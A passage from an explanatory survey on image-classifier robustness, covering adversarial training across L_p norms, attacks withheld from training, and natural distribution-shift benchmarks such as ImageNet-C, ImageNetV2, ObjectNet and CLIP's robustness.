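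The difference also affects which classifiers are robust. For a linear score with weights w, the largest shift an attacker can cause is

- ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) with an L_infinity budget of ε
- r · √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) with an L_2 budget of r
- B · (the largest |wᵢ|) with an L_1 budget of B

A defender can resist L_infinity attacks by relying on a few strong features, which keeps the sum of the weights low. Resisting L_1 attacks instead requires spreading the weight over many features so that no single feature matters much.

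Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one type of change must conflict with robustness to another. For example, the task of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and 900 weak features with means of 0.1y. An L_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but spreading the same budget over the weak features moves their average by only about 0.002.

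| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L_infinity budget 0.2 | L_1 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| averages the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

No classifier can resist both attacks. Suppose the attacker uses the L_infinity attack on inputs labelled +1, which shifts the means of the weak features from 0.1 to −0.1. On inputs labelled −1, the attacker uses the L_1 attack, which flips the strong feature. In both classes, the strong feature is now +1 with 95% probability and the weak features have means of −0.1. The two classes look identical, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy.

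### How well training in one norm protects against another

The conflict is milder on photographs. In tests by Kang and colleagues, L_infinity training at 4 levels raised the L_2 score from 17.2 to 73.6. L_2 training carried over even better, reaching an L_infinity score of up to 80.4, compared with 89.1 for the best L_infinity training. The L_2 ball's shape is between those of the other two, which may be why L_2 training is a better all-round choice.

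In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested L_1 attacks with a budget of 20 on ImageNet networks that had been trained differently, attacking only images that each network had classified correctly. An L_1 version of PGD fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 89.0% of these images, leaving it with an overall accuracy of about 8%. The same attack fooled XCiT-S12, a transformer trained on L_infinity attacks, on only 20.8%, so its accuracy fell from 73% to about 58%. The networks also differ in design, but the gap is large enough that the L_infinity training probably accounts for much of it.

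They also capped how much the attacker could change any single value, while keeping the L_1 budget the same. With a cap of 4/255, the attack still fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 85.0% of the images. For most images, the attacker could therefore replace a few conspicuous changes with many faint ones that also fit inside the usual L_infinity ball. On XCiT-S12, even a cap of 64/255 removed more than 5% of the attack's successes. We would expect this if L_infinity training had removed many of the faint, widespread adversarial examples and left the concentrated ones.

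Another L_1 attack, SLIDE, did not fit this pattern on ImageNet. It kept all its successes against XCiT-S12 under a cap of 4/255, but it fooled the network on only 6.0% of images, so it may have missed most of the concentrated examples. The searches also missed adversarial examples on ordinary networks. On a vision transformer, the L_1 version of PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, even though the uncapped attack could have used every capped perturbation.

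### Training on several norms at once

An obvious remedy is to train on every attack the defender expects. In joint training, the defender runs two or more attacks on each image and updates the network using the result with the highest loss. Training on two attacks takes about twice as much compute as training on one.

Kang and colleagues found that combining L_infinity and L_2 training raised the score on the withheld attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. With an L_infinity budget of 4 levels and an L_2 budget of 4.7, the jointly trained network scored almost the same as one trained on L_2 alone. It scored 81.2 against the L_2 attack, compared with 82.0 for the L_2-only network, and both scored 72.9 against L_infinity. The L_2 attack may have been more damaging on most images and so supplied most of the training examples.

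Other combinations did worse. At the largest budgets tested, training on L_infinity and L_1 attacks together made the network less robust to both than training on L_1 attacks alone. It scored 44 instead of 59 against L_infinity attacks, and 62 instead of 87 against L_1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on L_infinity, L_1 and L_2 attacks together and reached only 50% robust accuracy, partly because the training caused gradient masking. They also introduced affine attacks, which split a perturbation between two attack types, for example by using half of each budget. Against a linear classifier, an affine attack is no stronger than the better of the two separate attacks, because it shifts the score by a weighted average of their shifts. Against adversarially trained networks, affine attacks lowered accuracy further than the separate attacks did, so training on the separate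 attacks did not fully protect against mixtures of them.

Later methods have reduced the accuracy lost by training against several norms. Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 network on several norms, and Croce and Hein proposed fine-tuning a network that is already robust in one norm. Shirian and colleagues compared the multi-norm network with one of the same design trained only on L_1 attacks. At an L_1 budget of 4, their L_1 version of PGD caused the multi-norm network to misclassify 12.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 8.7% for the L_1-only network. Accuracy under attack on all test images was therefore about 72% for the multi-norm network and 80% for the L_1-only network. Most of this difference comes from their clean accuracy, which was 81.7% and 87.1%, respectively.

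### Rotation, warping and colour

Training a classifier to resist perturbations inside a norm ball does not guarantee that it will resist rotations and shifts, which usually move an image far outside the ball. Engstrom and colleagues showed that rotations and shifts alone can fool leading classifiers. They found the worst transformations by brute force, which is practical because there are few combinations to test. For example, 30 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts give only 750 versions of an image.

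A warping attack gives the attacker far more freedom. It assigns each pixel a small displacement and fills the pixel with the colour at the displaced position. The attacker uses gradients to choose the displacements, which are smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move together. Kang and colleagues tested this attack on a network trained with a very large L_2 budget of about 38. The network withstood slight warping well, but not stronger warping, so testing only slight warping would have overstated the protection.

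They also trained networks on warping and L_infinity attacks together. At moderate budgets, these networks scored 68 on L_infinity attacks and 63 on warping, close to the 72 and 68 that networks trained on only one attack scored at the same budgets. At the next higher budgets, the L_infinity score fell to 35, while the warping score was 65.

Colour attacks can leave an object's shape and brightness intact. Zimmerli and colleagues cite an attack that changes only hue and saturation and reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. In their own ImageNet test, they shifted each picture's hue at random by up to half the colour circle, and an ordinary ResNet-50 lost only 14.6% of its correct answers. The datasets and networks differ, but part of the gap is probably because the attack searches for a harmful colour, whereas the ImageNet test drew one at random. Neither network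 was trained on norm-bounded attacks.

### Attacks withheld from training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, first posted in 2019), a later version of the paper by Kang and colleagues, introduced a larger benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Its main test has eight attacks that developers may not use in training. Each attack alters the picture with a program controlled by a list of numbers, and PGD searches for the most harmful numbers. A norm limits those numbers, not the change to the pixels.

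For example, the "wood" attack overlays a pattern like tree rings, "glitch" shifts the colour channels in horizontal bands, and "kaleidoscope" adds coloured polygons. The table gives the accuracy of four ResNet-50 networks. CutMix augments training data by pasting part of one image into another and involves no attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary | CutMix | Trained on L_infinity, 8/255 | Trained on L_2, 5 |
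|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.1% | 78.6% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| L_infinity PGD, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| warping | 4.4% | 17.9% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| wood | 6.3% | 15.5% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| glitch | 0.4% | 2.5% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| pixelation | 0.3% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| snow | 0.1% | 3.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
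| striped (Gabor) noise | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| average of the eight withheld attacks | 1.6% | 6.1% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Both adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one on every withheld attack, but the gains against kaleidoscope and striped noise were tiny. CutMix protected against warping more than adversarial training did in either network, and it did not reduce clean accuracy.

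Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L_2 training as a stronger baseline than L_infinity training because its average is higher. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without it, the averages are 10.4% for L_infinity training and 10.2% for L_2 training. The JPEG attack changes the strengths of wave patterns in small patches of the picture, and converting pixels to these strengths roughly rotates the space of images. Rotation leaves an L_2 ball unchanged, unlike an L_infinity box, which probably explains why L_2 training helps so much against this attack. JPEG is also one of the six withheld attacks in the earlier benchmark, so the same effect may explain part of L_2 training's lead there.

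Large networks trained without attacks can match adversarially trained ones on this benchmark. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images, had the highest average, 27.7%. ConvNeXt-V2-large, also trained without attacks, averaged 19.2% despite having 0.0% accuracy under L_infinity PGD at 4/255. A network can therefore have some robustness outside the norm ball without being robust inside it.

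### Fine-tuning on geometric masks

Zimmerli and colleagues tested generalisation with a different kind of attack. Their "adversarial" images are pictures overlaid with a plainly visible, semi-transparent grid of coloured polygons. The attacker has only black-box access, does not tailor the grid to the network, and faces no norm bound.

They fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with masks on half the training images. The masks were triangles in one colour scheme for the first network, the same triangles in two schemes for the second, and varied shapes in both schemes for the third. All three then performed well on new shapes in a colour scheme used in their training. Masks of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's correct answers by 38.7% and 46.8%, but reduced each fine-tuned network's by less than 16%.

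New colours were harder. All three networks did worse on a colour scheme absent from training, and performance dropped most for the network trained on only one scheme. When both the shapes and the colours were new, the network with the most varied training did best, by 18 percentage points.

Six people also classified masked pictures into ten classes, with 25 pictures at each opacity. The masks were made of hexagons in the colours used to train the single-scheme network. Opacity runs from 0 (invisible) to 255 (solid), and the network was trained at 64.

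| Opacity | People | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 fine-tuned on one colour scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 99.1% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 52.1% | 97.4% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 26.2% | 87.2% |

People's average accuracy stayed above 93%, so the masks did not hide the objects. Zimmerli and colleagues describe people as more robust than the networks at every opacity, but the fine-tuned network scored slightly higher at opacities 64 and 96. With about 150 human answers per level, those differences are too small to mean much. The researchers did not test people on the new colour schemes.

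### General protection or a fit to the training attack?

These results may mean that norm-bounded training makes a network somewhat more robust in general. The ResNet-50 results on the eight withheld attacks support this, as does XCiT-S12's resistance to most L_1 attacks. Two ConvNeXt networks of about the same size also differed on ImageNet-UA, averaging 9.7% with ordinary training and 22.3% with L_infinity training. Training against small perturbations may make a network's output less sensitive to many kinds of change, including some that no norm ball contains.

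Other results suggest that adversarial training fits the network to the particular attack it uses. The clearest evidence is that as the L_infinity training budget rose from 4 to 32 levels, the L_infinity score improved while scores on other attacks fell. L_infinity and L_2 training also gave very different results against the JPEG attack, which suggests that the protection depends on the shape of the norm ball used in training. The mask experiment shows a similar dependence on the training examples, but it is not direct evidence about norm-bounded training.

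The two readings seem to apply at different perturbation budgets. Adversarial training at small budgets improved robustness to nearly every attack, but at large budgets, further gains against attacks in the training norm came with lower robustness to other attacks. The budget at which this shift happens depends on the norm and the training method, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one network design on 100 ImageNet classes.

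More varied training can improve robustness to attacks withheld from training. On a CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, an augmentation method that blends training images with complex patterns, to L_infinity training at 4/255. Average accuracy against the withheld attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% on the withheld attacks. They also report that a multi-norm method raised the average from 21.4% to 51.1%. However, the paper lists 45.8% for a network of the same design trained only on L_2 attacks, which reduces the gain to about five points.

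## What do the other ImageNet robustness tests measure?

Most other robustness tests for ImageNet classifiers measure how far accuracy falls when researchers either add ordinary faults, such as blur, to the standard test images or collect new pictures of the same classes. Unlike the attacks described so far, these tests don't involve searching for a harmful change. When the difference from the standard images comes from how unmodified pictures were collected, researchers call it a natural distribution shift.

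| Test set | Pictures | What it can show that a norm-bounded attack cannot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | standard test images with noise, blur, weather or compression effects | average accuracy under everyday faults |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, collected like the originals | whether accuracy holds on fresh photographs |
| ObjectNet | objects at random angles against random backgrounds | reliance on the usual viewpoint and setting |
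| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | errors on unaltered photographs |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and other renditions | recognition without realistic texture |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black and white sketches | recognition without colour |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | neighbouring frames of a video | whether an answer survives slight natural movement |

### Simulated noise, blur and weather

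*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions include camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. They do not depend on the network being tested, so the benchmark measures average accuracy across the corruptions rather than accuracy under the worst small change. Heavy fog also changes an image far more than the usual norm bound allows.

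For each type of corruption c, the score adds up a network's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₅)

The average over the 15 types, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. But ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean images (23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. They found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet by that measure. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images.

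### New photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period, gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions, and sampled 10,000 images. Every network they tested lost accuracy on the new images, usually 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

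Chance cannot explain these drops, because the sampling error is only about one point. Years of tuning networks to the old test images does not seem to explain them either, because the newest networks should then have lost the most. They lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the original accuracies returned almost exactly. But people do about equally well on both sets, according to research cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

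ObjectNet contains photographs that crowd workers took of objects in deliberately varied positions and settings, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

ImageNet-A's creators downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Human annotators then selected clear pictures of single objects from 200 classes. Scores therefore depend heavily on which network did the filtering. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A very low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the photographs are hard for classifiers in general.

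ImageNet-Vid-Robust is the closest of these tests to a norm-bounded attack. It contains groups of video frames that look alike to people. A network gets credit for a frame only if it also classifies the neighbouring frames correctly, up to ten on each side. The test therefore measures the worst case over about 20 real images instead of over every point in a norm ball. Slight movement of an object or the camera can change many pixel values by large amounts, so neighbouring frames may lie well outside the ball.

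### The linear trend

A network's accuracy on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2 closely. Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A network with 70% accuracy on the original images should get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a network with 80% should get about 68.6%.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar trends on other shifts, including satellite photographs from later years. They plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, because accuracy cannot rise in a straight line past 100%. On this scale, a line fitted to 219 models on ImageNetV2 had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. On a replication of CIFAR-10, even old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks. Training a network for longer or on more images from the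 same source moved it along the line but not above it.

The trend does not hold for every shift. On slides of breast cancer tissue, models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals used in training had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. The trend also fit poorly for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. Researchers therefore have to check the trend on each new test set before relying on it.

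### Effective and relative robustness

If better standard accuracy raises shifted accuracy anyway, a higher score on a shifted test set does not prove that a robustness method worked. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline β gives the shifted accuracy expected from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy.

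In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The table adds an invented baseline, β(x) = 1.1x − 20, with accuracies in percent.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected (invented baseline) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 79% | −3 points |

Model B is more accurate than model A on the shifted images, but only because its standard accuracy is higher. Compared with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy, A does much better and B does worse. B is still the better choice for someone who only wants the most correct answers on the shifted images.

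Effective robustness can also rise when a method makes a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which compares the model f′ produced by a method with the original model f:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose model A was made by applying a robustness method to an ordinary model with 88% standard accuracy. On the invented baseline, the ordinary model's shifted accuracy would be 76.8%. A useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness, but A's effective robustness is +7 points and its relative robustness is −1.8 points.

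### What raised models above the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including corruptions, attacks and natural shifts. They fitted the baseline to 78 models with ordinary training. The fit had an r² of 1.00 (to two decimal places) on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet.

Most methods designed to improve robustness did not lift models above the line on natural shifts, though adversarial training helped on some test sets. One clear exception was ImageNet-R, where combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points without extra data. Effective robustness on corrupted images was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

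Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 predicted by the baseline. On ImageNet-R, extra data brought gains of up to 29.1 points. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

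The number of images alone does not seem to explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Removing whole classes did not change it either. These experiments only made the dataset smaller, so they do not rule out a benefit from much larger datasets.

### CLIP and its training data

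CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, produced much larger gains. It learned by matching 400 million images to their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class and picks the best match, so it needs no training on ImageNet labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost about 12.

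CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including its use of language, its training loss and its data. To separate the effects of these differences, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some models on the images with this text, as in CLIP's training, and others on the same images with ordinary class labels. The models trained with text stayed roughly on the usual ImageNet line, so language supervision alone had not made them robust.

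Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the images whose captions contained a class name, using that class as the label. This network never used a language model, but it performed about as well as one trained in CLIP's way. They concluded that the more varied training images were the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly, by letting researchers use such images without labelling them by hand.

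The evidence from ImageNet captions comes from weak models. The best had 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the result might not hold for models as accurate as CLIP. The experiments also don't show which kinds of variety matter.

A model that loses less accuracy on shifted images does not always classify more of them correctly. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, found that on natural shifts a large CLIP model kept 93.8% of its 75.5% ImageNet accuracy, while EfficientNet-L2 kept 80.7% of its 88.3%. Both therefore got roughly 71% of the shifted images right. BASIC, which is similar to CLIP but was trained on 6.6 billion images, kept 97.3% of its 85.7%, or about 83%. On artificial changes such as blur and altered style, CLIP kept 67.6% of its ImageNet accuracy and EfficientNet-L2 kept 81.9%.

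### Are the shifted images new to the model?

Whether a test set is a distribution shift depends on the model's training data. Sketches are unusual for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, but web-scale datasets probably contain many drawings. ImageNet-Sketch may therefore measure how well CLIP's training data covers drawings more than how well CLIP handles unfamiliar images.

The test images may also be in the training data. The photographs in ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A came from public websites, so training sets collected from the web could include them or near copies. Such overlap could raise a model's score without making the model better at handling new images. Feuer and colleagues note that many of the training datasets are private, so outsiders cannot measure the overlap.

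Experiments with less familiar shifts support some caution. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) adapted CLIP models to new tasks, and the models often became highly accurate on them. But mild shifts of a kind rare in CLIP's training data reduced their performance disproportionately, compared with models trained from scratch.

### Label errors and saturation

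By 2026, the best classifiers had little room left to improve on ImageNet. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. EVA-02, a leading classifier, scored 91.4% on the new labels and 96.9% on single-class images whose old and new labels agreed. ImageNet-C uses the same validation images, so it inherits the labelling errors.

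General-purpose models gained more from the corrections. The score of GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that batch size and image order also substantially affected such models' scores, which makes comparisons with ordinary classifiers difficult.

Volkov and colleagues also estimated label errors in the shifted sets, using images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a CLIP-style model, gave the same answer. They used the new ImageNet labels to measure how often the shared answer was wrong on ImageNet. They then measured how often it contradicted the official label on each shifted set, and treated any excess over the ImageNet rate as label error. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

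| Test set | Images | Both models gave the official label | Estimated minimum share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 60% | 4.4% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 58% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 40% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 72% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 56% | 5.6% |

Each model's accuracy is at least the figure in the third column and could be much higher, so these figures do not show how close either model is to the ceiling. The error estimates also assume that the two models share mistakes no more often on the shifted images than on ImageNet. This is doubtful for unusual pictures, especially those in ImageNet-A, which were selected because a network had failed on them.

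*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) showed that selecting images that classifiers get wrong can also select wrong labels. All 66 classifiers tested on ImageNetV2 got the same 726 images wrong, and human relabelling found that 67% of these images had wrong labels. Wrong labels therefore account for much of the remaining error on ImageNetV2. ImageNet-A's labels were better, perhaps because people had checked its images. One annotator judged 10% of 140 labels wrong, about the same rate as in ImageNet, but could not judge another 60 because the images were too unclear.

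Label errors can change whether a model seems robust. Guo examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that a CLIP model failed to classify from any of 324 zoomed crops. Correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels raised the effective robustness of 22 models similar to CLIP from −3.7 to +2.1 points, but some corrections relied on AI judges. On the half of the set with human corrections, effective robustness stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4 points.

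### Generated images and graded shifts

Most of the natural test sets have only one level of difficulty, which can hide large differences between models. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on MNIST digits with little or no noise, then tested them with more noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.32, ordinary training reached 97.4% accuracy and a method called spectral decoupling reached 97.8%. At 0.48, ordinary training fell to 54.8% and spectral decoupling to 76.5%.

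Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench*, which uses an image generator to create graded shifts that look more realistic than ImageNet-C's corruptions. They trained a small add-on to the generator for each combination of class and shift. Increasing an add-on's strength gradually covers a scene in snow, for example, or makes it look more like a cartoon, while largely preserving its layout. The benchmark has about 192,000 images of 100 ImageNet classes, covering 14 shifts at five levels each.

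Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their rankings could change with how strongly the images were altered. A standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the models it was compared with under a slight painting style, but more under a strong one. They also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest level of alteration at which a classifier misclassified it. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but many appeared suddenly at one level of cartoon style, perhaps because the networks began to classify images as "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

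Their results complicate the finding that training data matters most. A vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet images without labels lost less accuracy than one of the same design pre-trained with labels on the larger ImageNet-21K. But the benchmark's score measures loss of accuracy relative to AlexNet's, not effective robustness, so it does not show whether either network would lie above the linear trend.

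Generated images also introduce errors. A ResNet-50 classified only 74% of the generator's images correctly before Dünkel and colleagues applied any shift. They filtered out images that no longer showed the right class, but a user study found that about 1% of the remaining images still failed to show it. The generator may also change other things along with the intended shift, so a wrong answer on a snowy image is not always due to the snow.

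## Does adversarial robustness help on corrupted or newly collected images?

Adversarial training helps little or not at all on newly collected photographs. On corrupted images, its effect depends on the type of corruption and the training budget. Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy, which usually lowers accuracy on shifted images too, so a gain in robustness is useful only if it outweighs that loss.

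### New photographs and video frames

Taori and colleagues also checked whether models that withstand attacks have effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (accuracy above the linear trend). They used PGD attacks with budgets of up to 2/255 in L_infinity and 0.5 in L_2. Among models without ordinary training, the correlation was −0.05, so robustness to these attacks did not predict effective robustness on the new photographs. Robustness to corruptions predicted it slightly better, with a correlation of 0.24.

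The correlations may be low partly because almost every model lies close to the linear trend on ImageNetV2, which leaves little variation for any predictor to explain. Even a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, one of the main exceptions, was only 2.1 points above the trend.

Standard accuracy is therefore the better guide for choosing a model, and adversarial training lowers it. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 9.8 points less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary one. On the trend line of Recht and colleagues, that gap corresponds to a drop of about 11 points on ImageNetV2.

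Adversarially trained networks look better on video tests, where a network must also classify neighbouring frames correctly. Their average effective robustness was 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust, a similar test. But for ResNet-50 models, their average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 points on YTBB-Robust.

The 6.7 means that adversarially trained networks got 6.7 more frames in every 100 right than ordinary networks with the same accuracy on single frames. The −8.5 means that someone who replaced an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one would get 8.5 fewer right. If the ordinary network lies on the trend, then

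relative robustness = effective robustness + change in expected accuracy

where expected accuracy is what the trend gives for a network's single-frame accuracy. The last term must be about −15 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −6 on YTBB-Robust. (These are rough figures, because the averages may cover different networks.) Adversarial training made the networks' answers more consistent from frame to frame, but the loss of single-frame accuracy cancelled the benefit.

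The ordinary ResNet-50 is thus the better choice for images like those in ImageNet-Vid-Robust. YTBB-Robust has only 2,530 test images, so a difference of 0.7 points there is too small to show which model is better. EfficientNet-L2, trained on extra data, had both high accuracy and effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two tests.

### Reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on the background of a picture. The background is a spurious feature, which often predicts the label but doesn't determine it. Most photographs of boats show water, for example, but a boat can also be in a garage. The boat's shape is a core feature. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed a linear model with both kinds of feature and showed why training against an attacker can make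 it rely more on the spurious ones.

Suppose a model estimates a number y from a core feature and a background feature, each usually close to y. Its estimates on ordinary images would be about the same whether it used only the core feature, with a weight of 1, or gave each feature a weight of ½. By the earlier formulas for linear scores, an attacker with budget ε can shift the estimate by the following amounts.

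| Weights (core, background) | L_1 attacker | L_2 attacker | L_infinity attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | ε | ε | ε |
| ½, ½ | 0.50ε | 0.71ε | ε |
| ½, ⅙, with a background signal three times as large | 0.50ε | 0.53ε | 0.67ε |

Using the background makes the model harder to attack in L_1 or L_2, because the attacker can no longer concentrate the whole budget on one decisive feature. An L_infinity attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so a second feature helps only if its signal is larger than the first's. But when a new photograph has an unrelated background, half of the model's estimate is wrong.

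In the general version, adversarial training of the linear model minimises

average of ( |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖ )²

Here ε‖w‖ is the largest shift the attacker can cause, given by the same formulas as before. Ordinary training omits the second term. With enough data, it gives spurious features no weight in this model, because they add no information once the core features are known. When the second term is included, spreading weight onto the spurious features can lower the total.

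Moayeri and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet with 20 adversarially trained ResNets, covering two network sizes, two norms and five budgets. A corruption such as blur affects the object and the background alike, so it preserves the usual correlation between them, whereas ObjectNet's photographs, which people took in their own homes, break it. ImageNet-C accuracy was a roughly constant fraction of ImageNet accuracy for all the networks, but ObjectNet accuracy was a smaller fraction for the adversarially trained networks than for the others.

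That comparison doesn't fully control for standard accuracy. Even without adversarial training, a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically gets about 64% on ImageNetV2, while one with 60% gets about 46%, so the weaker network keeps a smaller fraction of its accuracy. If ObjectNet follows a similar trend, part of the extra drop reflects lower standard accuracy rather than backgrounds. ObjectNet also changes the angle of the objects, which may also contribute to the drop.

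Two datasets with pasted backgrounds give more direct evidence. ImageNet-9 places each object on a background from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a network depends on backgrounds. This drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained on L_2 attacks and five of the ten trained on L_infinity attacks. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its correct answers when the backgrounds were random, while one trained at an L_2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

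The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer on these pictures, so the networks kept their adversarially trained features. Mismatched backgrounds then hurt all ten L_2 networks and six of the ten L_infinity networks more than they hurt ordinarily trained networks. The weaker effect for L_infinity training agrees with the linear model.

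They also added a spurious feature by tinting CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green according to their class. Networks trained on pictures whose tint matched the class more reliably were more accurate under attack, provided the test pictures were tinted too. Spurious features can therefore be hard to attack, although many accounts blame adversarial examples on them. For example, an attacker may find a large area of water harder to disguise than a small detail of a boat.

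### Exceptions: paintings and small budgets

ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, is the clearest exception among the natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network with feature denoising had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points, meaning that it correctly classified 5.7 more of every 100 renditions than its ordinary counterpart. But this is a single network, and the denoising layers may account for some of the gain.

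It was also not the most accurate network on ImageNet-R. A network trained with AdvProp (described below) reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy without extra data, although its effective robustness was only 7.5 points.

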